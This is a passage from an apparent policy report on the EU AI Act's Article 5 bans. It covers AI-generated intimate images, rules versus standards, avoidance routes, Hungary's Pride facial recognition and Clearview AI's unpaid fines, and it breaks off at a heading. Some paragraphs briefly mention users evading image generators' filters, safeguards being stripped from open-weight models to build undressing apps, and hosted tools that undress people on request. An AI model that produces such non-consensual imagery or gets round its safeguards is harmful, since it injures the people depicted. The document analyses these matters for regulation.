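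For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched about 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, 46 women and four men. The 46 are about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For another 22, a page placed a link to a nudifier next to their portrait or biography. Many of the other findings were traces in search results, some for content that may never have existed. The audit is therefore good evidence that women in politics are targets, but weaker evidence of how many already have fake nudes in circulation.

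Both sets of figures date from October 2026, after the law had passed, so they confirm the problem but could not have influenced the vote for the ban.

### What the text covers

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has freely given specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent. The person must consent to the generation or manipulation itself, so consent to the original photograph is not enough.

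The preamble to the European Union's amending law explains where the limits lie:

| Material made without the person's consent | Covered by point (ba)? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a real woman, based on her portrait | Yes |
| The same nude in an absurd setting, such as the surface of Mars | Yes, because only the person has to look real |
| A realistic picture of her in underwear that covers her intimate parts | No, unless it shows sexually explicit activity |
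| A cartoon nude of her | No |
| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No, because nobody is identifiable |
| An existing intimate photo with a new background or more contrast | No |
| An existing intimate photo altered to expose more of her body | Yes |

Paragraph 1b settles the last two cases by excluding changes that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the nature of a sexual activity. So using AI to sharpen a stolen intimate photo does not break this ban, though the victim may still rely on national laws that protect privacy and a person's image. The underwear example is a more serious gap, since such a picture can humiliate its victim too.

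The preamble also allows doctors to use AI depictions of a patient's body for medical purposes with the patient's consent. In exceptional cases, they may do so without consent if the patient cannot give it, for instance in an emergency.

Point (bb), on child sexual abuse material, is stricter. Consent is irrelevant, the child does not have to be real, and paragraph 1b does not apply. The only exception is for people who have a "without right" defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

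For both bans, paragraph 1a treats providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make the prohibited material.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct known misuse.

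A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who uses a badly protected image generator to make landscapes does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a prohibited picture by accident.

### One portrait and three tools

Suppose a man wants a fake nude of a colleague and has her portrait from the company website.

He first finds a dedicated undressing app. Its provider clearly intends it to make intimate images, so the only real defence is consent. Under the preamble, such a provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The sites that Mantzarlis examined mostly asked the user to tick a box or click through a warning, which would not show that the man's colleague had consented.

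To avoid exposing a real person, the testers uploaded a photorealistic picture of someone who does not exist. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This suggests that the sites check very little before they start, but it does not prove that they broke the ban, because an invented person cannot withhold consent.

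The man next tries a general image generator that runs on a company's own website. The company does not intend it for nudes, so its liability depends on its safeguards. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The company's safeguards must suit the particular system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely.

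If the generator blocks the request, the company has probably done what the law requires. If a user gets around the filter, their purpose makes the use illegal, but the company is not automatically liable. An authority would ask whether the company could have foreseen the workaround, whether it works repeatedly, and what the company did once it knew. A company that leaves a reported weakness open for months is in a much worse position than one that fixes it quickly. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for such pictures, but users can evade the blocks. On her reading, if a general system fails the test, only the part that generates the prohibited content becomes illegal.

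Finally, the man finds an app built on an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download and change. The original developer published the model with safeguards, but someone else removed them and turned the model into an undressing app. That person is now the provider of a new system and is responsible for it. The original developer is probably not liable if the alteration was significant. If the model would have produced the same picture as published, or after a trivial change, the developer may also be liable, even if it released the model for free.

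The hardest case is when the second person shares only the altered parameters, without an app. Article 5 bans AI systems, and a file of parameters is arguably not yet a system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, considers it uncertain whether the ban covers such sharing. This matters in practice because at least two of the big nudifier sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found in July 2026 that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would undress a woman on a plain request. Only 3% had any moderation.

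It is also unclear whether the ban applies to the man. Alexandersson writes that it binds private individuals, but the Act's exemption for purely personal use might cover the man unless his country's criminal law forbids making the picture, not just sharing it.

### Real products and a foreign example

The ban on AI-made intimate images began with products that Europeans were using and that had harmed people, whereas the ban on social scoring began with a mistaken picture of a foreign government. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, has herself been a target of deepfakes, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

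The social scoring clause has to describe a kind of treatment in general terms, and it probably doesn't cover Rongcheng's early pilot, the real scheme closest to the one lawmakers feared. The clause on intimate images names a recognisable product. Its rule on safeguards can also cover a general chatbot like Grok, which a ban on dedicated apps would not have done.

The scandal gave lawmakers good evidence that the pictures were harmful, but it did not settle how much a company must do to stop its customers from making them.

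### How good a safeguard must be

The ban is close to a bright-line rule for dedicated undressing apps. For general image generators, it is a standard that works much like the duties for high-risk systems, because the company has to assess and reduce the risk itself.

Critics object to the resulting uncertainty for different reasons. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, which it believes would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" pages that lead people to nudifiers. Both groups want to know where a developer's responsibility ends, which the phrase "significant technical modification" doesn't define.

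Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble also allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts is a large reduction, yet it would still let through 1,000 pictures in a million attempts. A small company cannot tell from the text whether its filter is good enough, and the answer will change as other companies' filters improve.

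The reply is that a flat rule would work worse. Banning every system able to make such pictures would have outlawed most capable image generators, including those used for advertising, film and medical teaching, because users can sometimes evade even the large companies' filters. Banning only systems intended for the purpose would have left Grok legal, and the maker of a nudifier could have tried to escape the ban by calling it a photo editor. In the preamble, lawmakers cite the limited duty to take "reasonable and adequate" measures to argue that the ban respects free expression and the freedom to run a business.

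That is a convincing reason to use a standard, but not to leave its level so open. Regulators could set a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of attempts and lower it as safeguards improve. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and the test could still allow for differences between a website and a downloadable model. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the two bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies had no final guidance when the bans took effect.

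Any such test would need suitable pictures. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full insight into how nudifiers process uploads, or letting testers use photographs that real people have donated for the purpose. A regulator could use these photographs to find out whether a site asks the person in the picture for permission or only the person who uploaded it.

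## When a flat ban beats judging case by case

The dispute over how good an image generator's safeguards must be is part of an old debate in legal theory about whether to govern by rules or standards. Economists compare the costs of the two methods. Other scholars ask how far to trust the people who judge individual cases.

### Deciding before or after people act

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of how to write laws, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out what a rule forbids before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard forbids afterwards.

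A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the practice first, but a standard takes more work to use. Everyone affected has to guess what a court would decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court has to study the practice in each case. This favours rules for common situations and standards for rare ones. If 10,000 employers wonder whether they may read their employees' emotions, it takes less work to settle the matter once, but a court can deal with a question that comes up twice in ten years.

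People are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. Under a vague standard, some will take risks they shouldn't and others will abandon harmless plans. Companies can also take advantage of a standard by exaggerating what a safer design would cost, since they know the real figure better than any regulator.

Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and case-by-case judgment from the question of how detailed a law should be. Critics often blame the use of rules for a poor fit that comes from a particular rule being too simple. A speed limit that varied with the weather and the time of day would still be a rule, and it would allow fewer dangerous drives than a single fixed limit, but drivers would find it harder to learn.

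### Why officials should sometimes follow a bad fit

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats imperfect fit with a rule's purpose as part of what makes it a rule. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that customers can eat in peace. The ban excludes a well-behaved guide dog and doesn't mention bears. If the staff admit the guide dog and turn away the bear because that serves the purpose, they are using "no dogs" as a rule of thumb. It is a rule in Schauer's sense only if they treat the wording itself as a reason to act, even when the result is silly. Better drafting helps, but a rule that fits every case its drafters considered may still go wrong in one nobody imagined.

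Schauer defends flat bans with an example from American law, which forbids electronic surveillance without a court order except in certain emergencies involving national security or organised crime. A police officer might reasonably believe that listening to some other dangerous suspect would do more good than harm. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer create a new exception, because officers with that power would sometimes misjudge.

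On this view, the better procedure is the one that makes fewer mistakes in total. If one procedure makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions and another makes ten, the first is better even if its six mistakes are obvious and shocking. Schauer compares people who reject a rule because of one bad result to a gambler who throws a double six and concludes that twelve is more likely than seven.

Rules also settle who may decide. The American constitution sets a minimum age of 30 for senators. Congress might be right that 35 would now be better, but it has no authority to change the age by itself. Similarly, European police may not add to the 16 kinds of crime that justify live face recognition, however good their reasons.

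Schauer doesn't conclude that rules are always better. He has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate officials' mistakes and pay too little attention to the harm that officials fail to prevent. Whether a rule is better depends on the officials, the country and the period, so someone who wants to ban a practice has to explain why the decision-makers involved would do worse without a ban.

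Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, likewise wants lawmakers to compare the faults of rules and case-by-case judgment in each setting. He also suggests making rules less rigid, for example by letting officials and citizens make exceptions, a power Schauer would deny the police officer. Another way is to give people a right and let them decide how to use it. The ban on AI-made intimate images partly works this way because the person depicted can consent, but an employee's consent does not lift the ban on reading emotions at work.

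### A model with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers can show how these considerations interact. A world with no regulation scores zero. Each method gains points for the harm it prevents and loses points for its costs and for the useful activity it stops.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of uses | 1,000 |
| *p* | Share of uses that are harmful | Varies |
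| *H* | Harm from each harmful use | 10 |
| *B* | Benefit from each harmless use | 5 |
| *a* | Share of harmful uses that continue through avoidance of the ban | Varies |
| *F* | Fixed cost of the ban | 500 |
| *d* | Share of harmful uses that reviewers catch | 0.7 |
| *f* | Share of harmless uses that reviewers wrongly block | 0.1 |
| *c* | Cost of reviewing each use | 1 |

The two methods yield:

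- Ban: *n*[*pH*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*B*] − *F*
- Review: *n*[*pHd* − (1 − *p*)*Bf* − *c*]

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 uses are harmful and that a fifth of the harmful ones continue despite the ban. The ban stops the other 760, which prevents 7,600 points of harm. It also stops all 50 harmless uses, which were worth 250 points, and costs 500 points to run, so its net benefit is 6,850 points. Reviewers judging case by case catch 665 harmful uses, wrongly block five harmless ones and cost 1,000 points, for a net benefit of 5,625 points.

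| Share harmful | Avoidance | Ban | Review | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 6,850 | 5,625 | Ban |
| 40% | 20% | −300 | 1,500 | Review |
| 95% | 50% | 4,000 | 5,625 | Review |

With 20% avoidance, the ban beats review only if more than about 73% of the uses are harmful. If fewer than about 42% are harmful, the ban is worse than no regulation. With 50% avoidance, review is better even if every use is harmful, because the ban stops only half of them while reviewers catch 70%. The number of uses also matters, as Kaplow's analysis would suggest. Even in the first row, the ban would lose if there were fewer than about 290 uses, because its fixed cost would be spread over too few cases.

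The share of harmful uses depends on how lawmakers define the practice. AI scores of individuals include many useful credit and fraud checks, so a flat ban on all of them would do badly. Lawmakers can raise the harmful share by adding conditions that exclude harmless uses, but each condition may also make the ban easier to avoid. If police may not predict crimes "solely" from a profile, for instance, they have a reason to add one more fact to the file. And if a condition requires judgment, as "disproportionate" does, authorities still have to review cases one by one. The social scoring ban includes that condition, so it carries the high fines of a ban but still requires much of the case-by-case review that a standard would.

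### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows the true share of harmful uses, but if lawmakers can assign odds to the possible shares, they can compare average results. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 95% or 40%, with 20% avoidance. The ban yields 3,275 on average and review about 3,563, so review is slightly better. But Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for certain AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. In that case lawmakers have no averages to compare, and a confident calculation for or against a ban would be misleading.

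The same paper objects that measures of risk reflect dominant ideas about whose interests matter most. In the model, someone has to choose *H* and *B*. A welfare agency can count exactly how much money it recovers but may not even record a claimant's month without income.

The model also leaves out the value of learning. If lawmakers in the example could find out which share was correct, they could choose the better method each time and gain 4,175 on average, about 600 more than by always using review. Review provides some of this knowledge because reviewers see both harmless and harmful cases, whereas after a ban authorities mostly see the people they catch.

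Irreversible harm can outweigh the value of learning. The model treats a thousand people who each lose a little as equal to one family that loses its home. Lawmakers can lift a ban that proves too strict, and the practice's benefits will usually return, but they cannot undo the evictions and divorces that followed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. When a mistake can't be corrected, there is a good case for banning the practice first and relaxing the ban once there is evidence that it is safe.

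### Limits that do not depend on cost

Some people reject weighing harms against benefits because they think certain treatment violates human dignity even if everyone else gains more than the victim loses. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, reasoning that the state would be using the innocent passengers as objects to save others. On this view, software that infers people's religion from their faces is unacceptable even if it is accurate, and its benefits shouldn't count.

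Few rights are absolute. Freedom from torture is, but European courts allow governments to limit the right to private life if the limit is proportionate. The Hague District Court weighed privacy against fraud control before it ruled against SyRI. Someone who wants an absolute ban therefore has to show that the practice is more like torture than like an excessive search of records.

Mistrust of officials can justify an absolute rule even for people who accept exceptions in principle. Schauer imagines someone who believes that all torture is wrong except the torture of torturers. That person might still support a rule against all torture, because fewer people would then torture those who are not torturers. Officials are especially likely to misjudge when they gain from the result, as the Dutch tax authority did when it reclaimed childcare benefits.

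A legislature may also want to commit itself to a ban before pressure comes. After a terrorist attack, voters and police will demand more surveillance, and few politicians will want to argue about proportionality. Schauer considers it reasonable for people to give up a power in advance because they fear they will underestimate their own errors. But a legislature that commits itself early knows less, and it may bind its successors to an answer that made sense only under the old conditions.

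Finally, lawmakers can use a ban as a public signal. A company that must assess its own risks can treat an objection from staff as one more item in the assessment. If the law forbids the product, an engineer can simply refuse to build it, and investors know not to fund it. However, companies may assume that practices the law doesn't ban are acceptable.

All four arguments favour bans that people can recognise in advance. They give less support to the social scoring ban, which is mostly a standard.

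### Other ways to control scoring

Critics of the scoring ban would rather regulate scoring, and they propose several ways to do it. They point to hospitals, which used scores to decide who got a ventilator during the worst weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Without scores, doctors would still have had too few ventilators and would have had to choose between patients in some other way.

Officials can also be biased, inconsistent or secretive, so a regulator should compare an AI score with the human decision it replaces. It would then regulate only the risks that AI makes worse, such as hidden links between different parts of a person's life or one error repeated across millions of cases. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison for bail decisions in the United States and found that a machine-learning model predicted better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court.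 The approach works only if the human process is an acceptable starting point, because software slightly less biased than the biased inspectors it replaces would pass the test.

One proposal is to publish catalogues of permitted data and penalties, modelled on China's national credit catalogues. A European version for welfare could permit income and rent, exclude nationality, and forbid agencies to stop payments because of a score. Claimants could see the list and argue about it. Agencies would lose some accuracy, because machine learning often finds useful patterns in data that nobody thought to list. A catalogue can also permit harsh penalties, as China's does.

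Regulators could set minimum standards for data quality, require regular reports and let independent boards test important systems. The legal scholars Saul Levmore and Frank Fagan suggest having algorithms compete. If two systems score the same claimants and one flags far more immigrants without finding more fraud, the difference is evidence of a problem that a single claimant would struggle to prove. People also need a way to see and correct their own records.

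**Scoring should start with a trial.** Chinese market regulators sometimes show a compliance score only to the company concerned and to other regulators, so that the company can fix problems before anyone punishes it. A European agency could calculate scores for a year without acting on them, then check which claims were wrong. This would measure accuracy at little risk to claimants, but it would reveal less about what happens when a family loses its benefits.

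These proposals leave room for bans, because a catalogue is a set of small bright-line rules. A rule against using nationality, or against suspending payments before an investigation, would be a flat ban on a narrow practice that is nearly always harmful, which is where a ban does best in the model. For the rest of scoring, where useful and harmful systems look alike from outside, audits and trials are more promising than a prohibition whose limits nobody can predict.

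### Capable and honest reviewers

The main objection is that the results of review depend on how good the reviewers are. In the model, they catch 70% of harmful uses. If they caught only half, the ban would again beat review in the third row of the table, 4,000 to 3,725, even though half of the harmful uses avoided the ban.

Judging case by case depends on reliable reviewers, and the European welfare cases give reason to doubt that they will be. Dutch officials couldn't see how the childcare model worked, and it took journalists to expose the Swedish one. Reviewers may lack technical staff, depend on the agency they review for information, or belong to the same government. Their mistakes are also unlikely to cancel out, because a reviewer who accepts a bad argument once will probably accept it again.

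A ban doesn't remove this problem entirely. Someone still has to inspect systems, decide whether the conditions apply and impose fines. A weak or friendly authority will let more avoidance through. But a bright-line rule is easier to enforce. An inspector needs less skill to find nationality in a list of inputs than to judge whether a score was fair, and outsiders can more easily notice if the inspector ignores a violation.

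### Blinding lasers and landmines

Arms control includes older bans with a known record. In 1995, for example, governments agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had worked on such weapons, and a Chinese manufacturer was already marketing one. The United States cancelled one of its programmes that year. Nobody has documented widespread use since.

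The protocol on blinding laser weapons is narrowly worded. It allows lasers that guide missiles or damage optical equipment, even if they blind someone incidentally, and it does not cover dazzling weapons that blind people only temporarily. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding its crew with a laser. Most armies also gave up little by accepting the ban, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and did not yet rely on blinding lasers. It is therefore hard to know how much of the ban's success came from the law.

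The more ambitious Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Governments had used these mines for decades, and many generals considered them useful. The treaty rests on the judgment that the harm to civilians outweighs the mines' military value everywhere, so no commander may argue that a particular minefield is justified. According to the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), children make up 36% of the civilian casualties of known age recorded since 1999.

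Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that clearance work in 2025 cleared 163 square kilometres of land and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines. Casualties had fallen by 2013, but they are now about twice as high as they were then.

Casualties have since risen. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which attributes the rise partly to new use, production and acquisition. The Associated Press attributes it mainly to Myanmar and Syria. Myanmar has never joined the treaty, and Syria was not a member during its civil war. The AP's figures also include casualties from unexploded ordnance, so they are a poor measure of how well members obey the ban.

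The withdrawals are a clearer sign of weakness. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Its drafters had expected governments to want mines most in wartime, so a country at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. These five left while at peace. They had to act openly and in advance because of the commitment, but they abandoned it once they believed they might need the weapon.

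Governments gave up less by banning blinding lasers than by banning mines. Few armies depended on the lasers, but mines are cheap, familiar and useful to a country that fears invasion. Scoring software is more like mines, because the agencies and companies bound by the European ban already use it and have reasons to keep it.

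## How the bans are avoided and enforced

An agency or company that wants to keep a banned tool can look for a condition in the ban that the tool does not meet, or change the tool so that it no longer meets one of the conditions. This is avoidance if the effect on people stays much the same. But a call centre that removes emotion recognition from its software, so that employees' moods no longer affect their pay, has obeyed the law.

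In the table, a route is "documented" if someone is known to have used it, "alleged" if critics accuse someone of using it, and "possible" if the wording leaves room for it but no case is publicly known.

| Route | Ban it could escape | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a nominal human decision | Crime prediction, social scoring | Possible; documented in a similar form under data protection law |
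| Replacing AI with simple rules | Any, especially social scoring | Possible |
| Predicting crime by place, not person | Crime prediction | Documented as a practice, but older than the ban |
| Claiming a safety purpose | Emotion recognition | Possible |
| Invoking national security | Any | Possible |
| Selling abroad | Any | Documented before the bans |
| Searching recorded footage, not live video | Live identification by police | Alleged in Hungary |

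### Human approval and simple programs

Police can try to avoid the ban on predicting crimes "solely" from a profile by adding something to the file, such as an officer's approval or one more fact. In its Guidelines, the Commission says any added element must be real, substantial and meaningful. For social scoring, an official's approval doesn't exempt a decision from the ban if the score still played a sufficiently important part in it.

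The closest documented case is SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice considered how lenders used the credit score in practice. An inspector could do the same by comparing scores with decisions. If officials follow 998 of 1,000 recommendations and spend a minute on each file, their approval is probably a formality. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show this by itself, because officials should usually agree with a model that is usually right. The inspector would also need to know whether officials saw the evidence behind the score and could overrule it without getting into trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the Dutch data protection authority's guidance on "meaningful human intervention", written for the GDPR, could help in such cases.

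An agency could also replace its AI with fixed points set by officials, as in Rongcheng's early pilot, and would then probably be outside the ban. If it instead trained a model on past fraud cases, copied the resulting weights into a spreadsheet and deleted the model, the spreadsheet would only add up points, but machine learning would have produced them. An authority could reasonably treat this as an AI system, since the Commission's definition depends on how developers built a system as well as on how it runs. No court has ruled on this question. The GDPR applies in either case, and the Dutch judgment against SyRI shows that a court can stop a scoring system without deciding whether it is AI.

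### Places, safety and sales abroad

Programs that forecast where crimes will happen, such as CAS and Precobs, are older than the ban on crime prediction, so they are not evidence that police switched from assessing people to assessing places in order to avoid the ban. A place forecast can still become a forecast about a person, for example if police add "lives in a high-risk street" to a resident's file and a system uses it to calculate that resident's risk of offending.

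Employers might present emotion recognition as a safety measure. For example, a haulage company may install a camera that detects when drivers are falling asleep, since fatigue does not count as an emotion. The same camera might also be able to infer anger, and the company could plausibly claim that angry drivers cause accidents. Under the Guidelines, it would have to show an objective need and consider less intrusive methods. An inspector could also check whether the results trigger a warning in the cab, which is consistent with a safety purpose, or go to the personnel department in a monthly anger report, which is not.

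The national security exemption is the widest way around the bans, because it takes a system out of the whole Act. According to the preamble, the Act applies again as soon as someone uses an exempt system for ordinary policing, even temporarily. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications data, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. But that case concerned duties imposed on telecoms companies, and a government that runs its own cameras with its own staff is in a stronger position to claim the exemption. No government has publicly used the exemption to defend a practice listed in Article 5, though an intelligence agency would be unlikely to disclose that it had.

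Article 5 does not stop European companies from selling banned systems to customers abroad, as long as nobody uses the output in the Union. In 2023 the Parliament proposed a clause covering companies based in the Union that supply prohibited systems outside it, but the final Act does not contain the clause. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a Dutch company had sold emotion recognition software to Chinese institutions, some of them connected with public security. EU export law lets governments require a licence for some surveillance technology when a buyer might use it for repression, but they decide on each sale separately rather than banning such exports. A Dutch supplier may therefore be able to sell emotion recognition software to a Chinese school, even though Article 5 bans its use in Dutch schools.

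### Facial recognition at Budapest Pride

Hungary is the best-known test of the ban on live identification. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz, adopted a law against assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing LGBTQ content to children. Magyar Közlöny's *Act III of 2025* (2025), the official gazette text, gives child protection as the reason. The law required the police to ban such assemblies, which in practice meant Pride marches, and made attending them a petty offence with a fine of up to about 500 euros.

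The same law widened the use of facial recognition. Until then the police could use automated comparison for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention. From 15 April 2025 they could use it for any petty offence, including jaywalking, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals from Hungarian human rights groups.

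*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, by four lawyers and campaigners (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues), describes how Hungary's facial recognition system works. Police film an assembly and send still images to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Its software converts each face into a biometric template, a numerical description, and compares it with templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The software returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police decide which of them, if any, is the suspect. Part of this account is assumed from the text of the law, in particular that officers at a demonstration can connect to the system directly. The campaigners filed a freedom of information request to check this.

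The direct connection matters because the ban covers only "real-time" identification. In the Guidelines, the Commission treats identification as real-time unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene. The ban therefore applies if an officer photographs a marcher and receives five possible names four minutes later, while the marcher is still in the street, but not if the police search the footage a week later. A Commission spokesperson said in 2025 that the legality of Hungary's plan would depend on this distinction, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) noted that later searches are only classed as high-risk, with rules due in 2026. Lawmakers have postponed those rules to December 2027, so police who wait a week currently face neither the ban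 nor the high-risk duties, although data protection law still applies.

Hungary could also argue that the ban doesn't apply, because it concerns law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences, and Hungarian law classifies attending a banned march as an infraction. Simon and colleagues reply that the Court of Justice also considers the nature of an offence and the severity of its penalty, whatever a country calls it. Otherwise any government could escape the ban by renaming an offence. Hungarian law also puts infractions under the EU's data protection rules for police, which apply to criminal matters. Even if Hungary won this argument, it would have to justify the practice under the GDPR, which also restricts the use of biometric data.

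No exception to the ban seems to fit, because marching at Pride is not among the 16 kinds of crime and marchers are not an imminent threat. In Zsiros's *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* (2025), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the plan a breach of it. His former adviser Laura Caroli argued in heise online's *Pride parades* that the plan would still breach the Act even if Hungary invoked national security or described Pride as a terrorist threat.

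The police banned Budapest Pride on 19 June 2025, but it went ahead on 28 June. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) estimates that 300,000 people marched. The threat of facial recognition did not prevent a large turnout, though nobody can count those who stayed at home because of it. Another 10,000 people marched in the city of Pécs in October. People saw facial recognition vans at both marches, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, a European group that supports civil society organisations. The sightings suggest that the police brought the equipment, but they don't show whether officers identified anyone or how quickly.

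Early in 2026 prosecutors charged Gergely Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, and Géza Buzás-Hábel, a teacher who organised the Pécs march. Both had organised their marches openly, so the police did not need software to identify them. ILGA-Europe's timeline, which runs to March 2026, lists no fine against an ordinary participant.

Orbán lost the election in April 2026, and on 21 April the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law behind the march bans violated EU law. Prosecutors dropped both cases, citing that judgment, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian prosecutors drop Pride-related charges* (2026) reports. The police allowed the Budapest march in June although the law against it was still in force. A lawyer quoted in Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) suspected that the change of government was the reason.

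On 13 October the new parliament removed the anti-LGBTQ provisions on which the march bans depended from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). The power to use facial recognition for any petty offence was meant to support the same policy, but it is in a different act and may still be in force. Meduza's account of the vote does not mention it. Human rights groups had asked parliament in June to reverse that change separately, and in July TASZ (2026), the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, proposed limits on police facial recognition at assemblies.

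The marchers won through an election and a judgment about discrimination. No court ruled on whether the police system was "real-time", which is the most important question about Article 5 in this case.

### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

The American company Clearview AI lets police forces search its database of scraped faces, which number 60 billion according to the headline of Czech journalist Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Privacy groups filed complaints against the company in several European countries in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021).

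Besides the Italian, French and Dutch fines, Greece fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022. In 2023 the French authority added 5.2 million because the company had ignored its order to stop collecting the data of people in France and to delete what it already held. The fines total more than 95 million euros, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company has no office in the Union whose assets an authority could seize, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' regulatory fines. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's enforcement of the GDPR that is not going well so far.

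Some authorities and campaigners have turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Managers in New York can ignore a fine, but they may have to worry about a criminal case when they travel to Europe.

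Clearview has contested its penalty in Britain, which has kept its own version of the GDPR. In 2022 the British regulator, the ICO, fined it 7.5 million pounds and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, but a higher tribunal ruled in favour of the ICO in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police does not exempt a company from the British law, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

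Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This matters because data protection law applies to a company with no British office if it monitors people in Britain. The company also warns that an order to delete data could end its business. This is plausible because a photograph from the internet often doesn't show where the person lives, so it may be impossible to remove only the British faces. The difficulty also illustrates why lawmakers wanted to stop such databases before anyone built them.

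The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping may do little against Clearview, which says it has no customers in the Union. The GDPR may therefore reach further than the ban that Clearview inspired. The ban would be more useful against a European company that copied Clearview, because authorities could inspect its offices and seize its bank accounts.

European authorities can also punish Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor after officers used the service. Article 5 apparently doesn't cover the use of an existing database, so an authority would still need to use data protection law to punish such a customer.

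### Has anyone changed a product?

If the bans work, some companies and agencies should have withdrawn products or removed features since February 2025. There is little public evidence of this, but it may be happening quietly. A company that switches off emotion recognition for its European customers has no reason to announce that it used to sell something now illegal.

In the clearest recent withdrawal, the Swedish social insurance agency dropped its selection model during an inquiry under data protection law, not the AI Act. Two well-known changes in emotion recognition came too early for the ban to explain them. The recruitment company HireVue gave up facial analysis of job applicants by early 2021, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the emotion feature of its face recognition service. Both followed public criticism. Companies can therefore drop such features and stay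 in business, and a later withdrawal would not necessarily be due to Article 5.

Some changes are hard to classify. A call centre might stop analysing its agents' voices and instead analyse the words of their emails for signs of anger, which the Commission considers outside the ban. The agents would no longer have to control their tone of voice, which is a real gain if voice analysis was unreliable or intrusive. But if the manager still used an anger score to decide on bonuses, they would gain very little. To classify the change, an authority would have to compare what happens to employees before and after it, and the wording of the ban does not require this.

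### Who enforces Article 5

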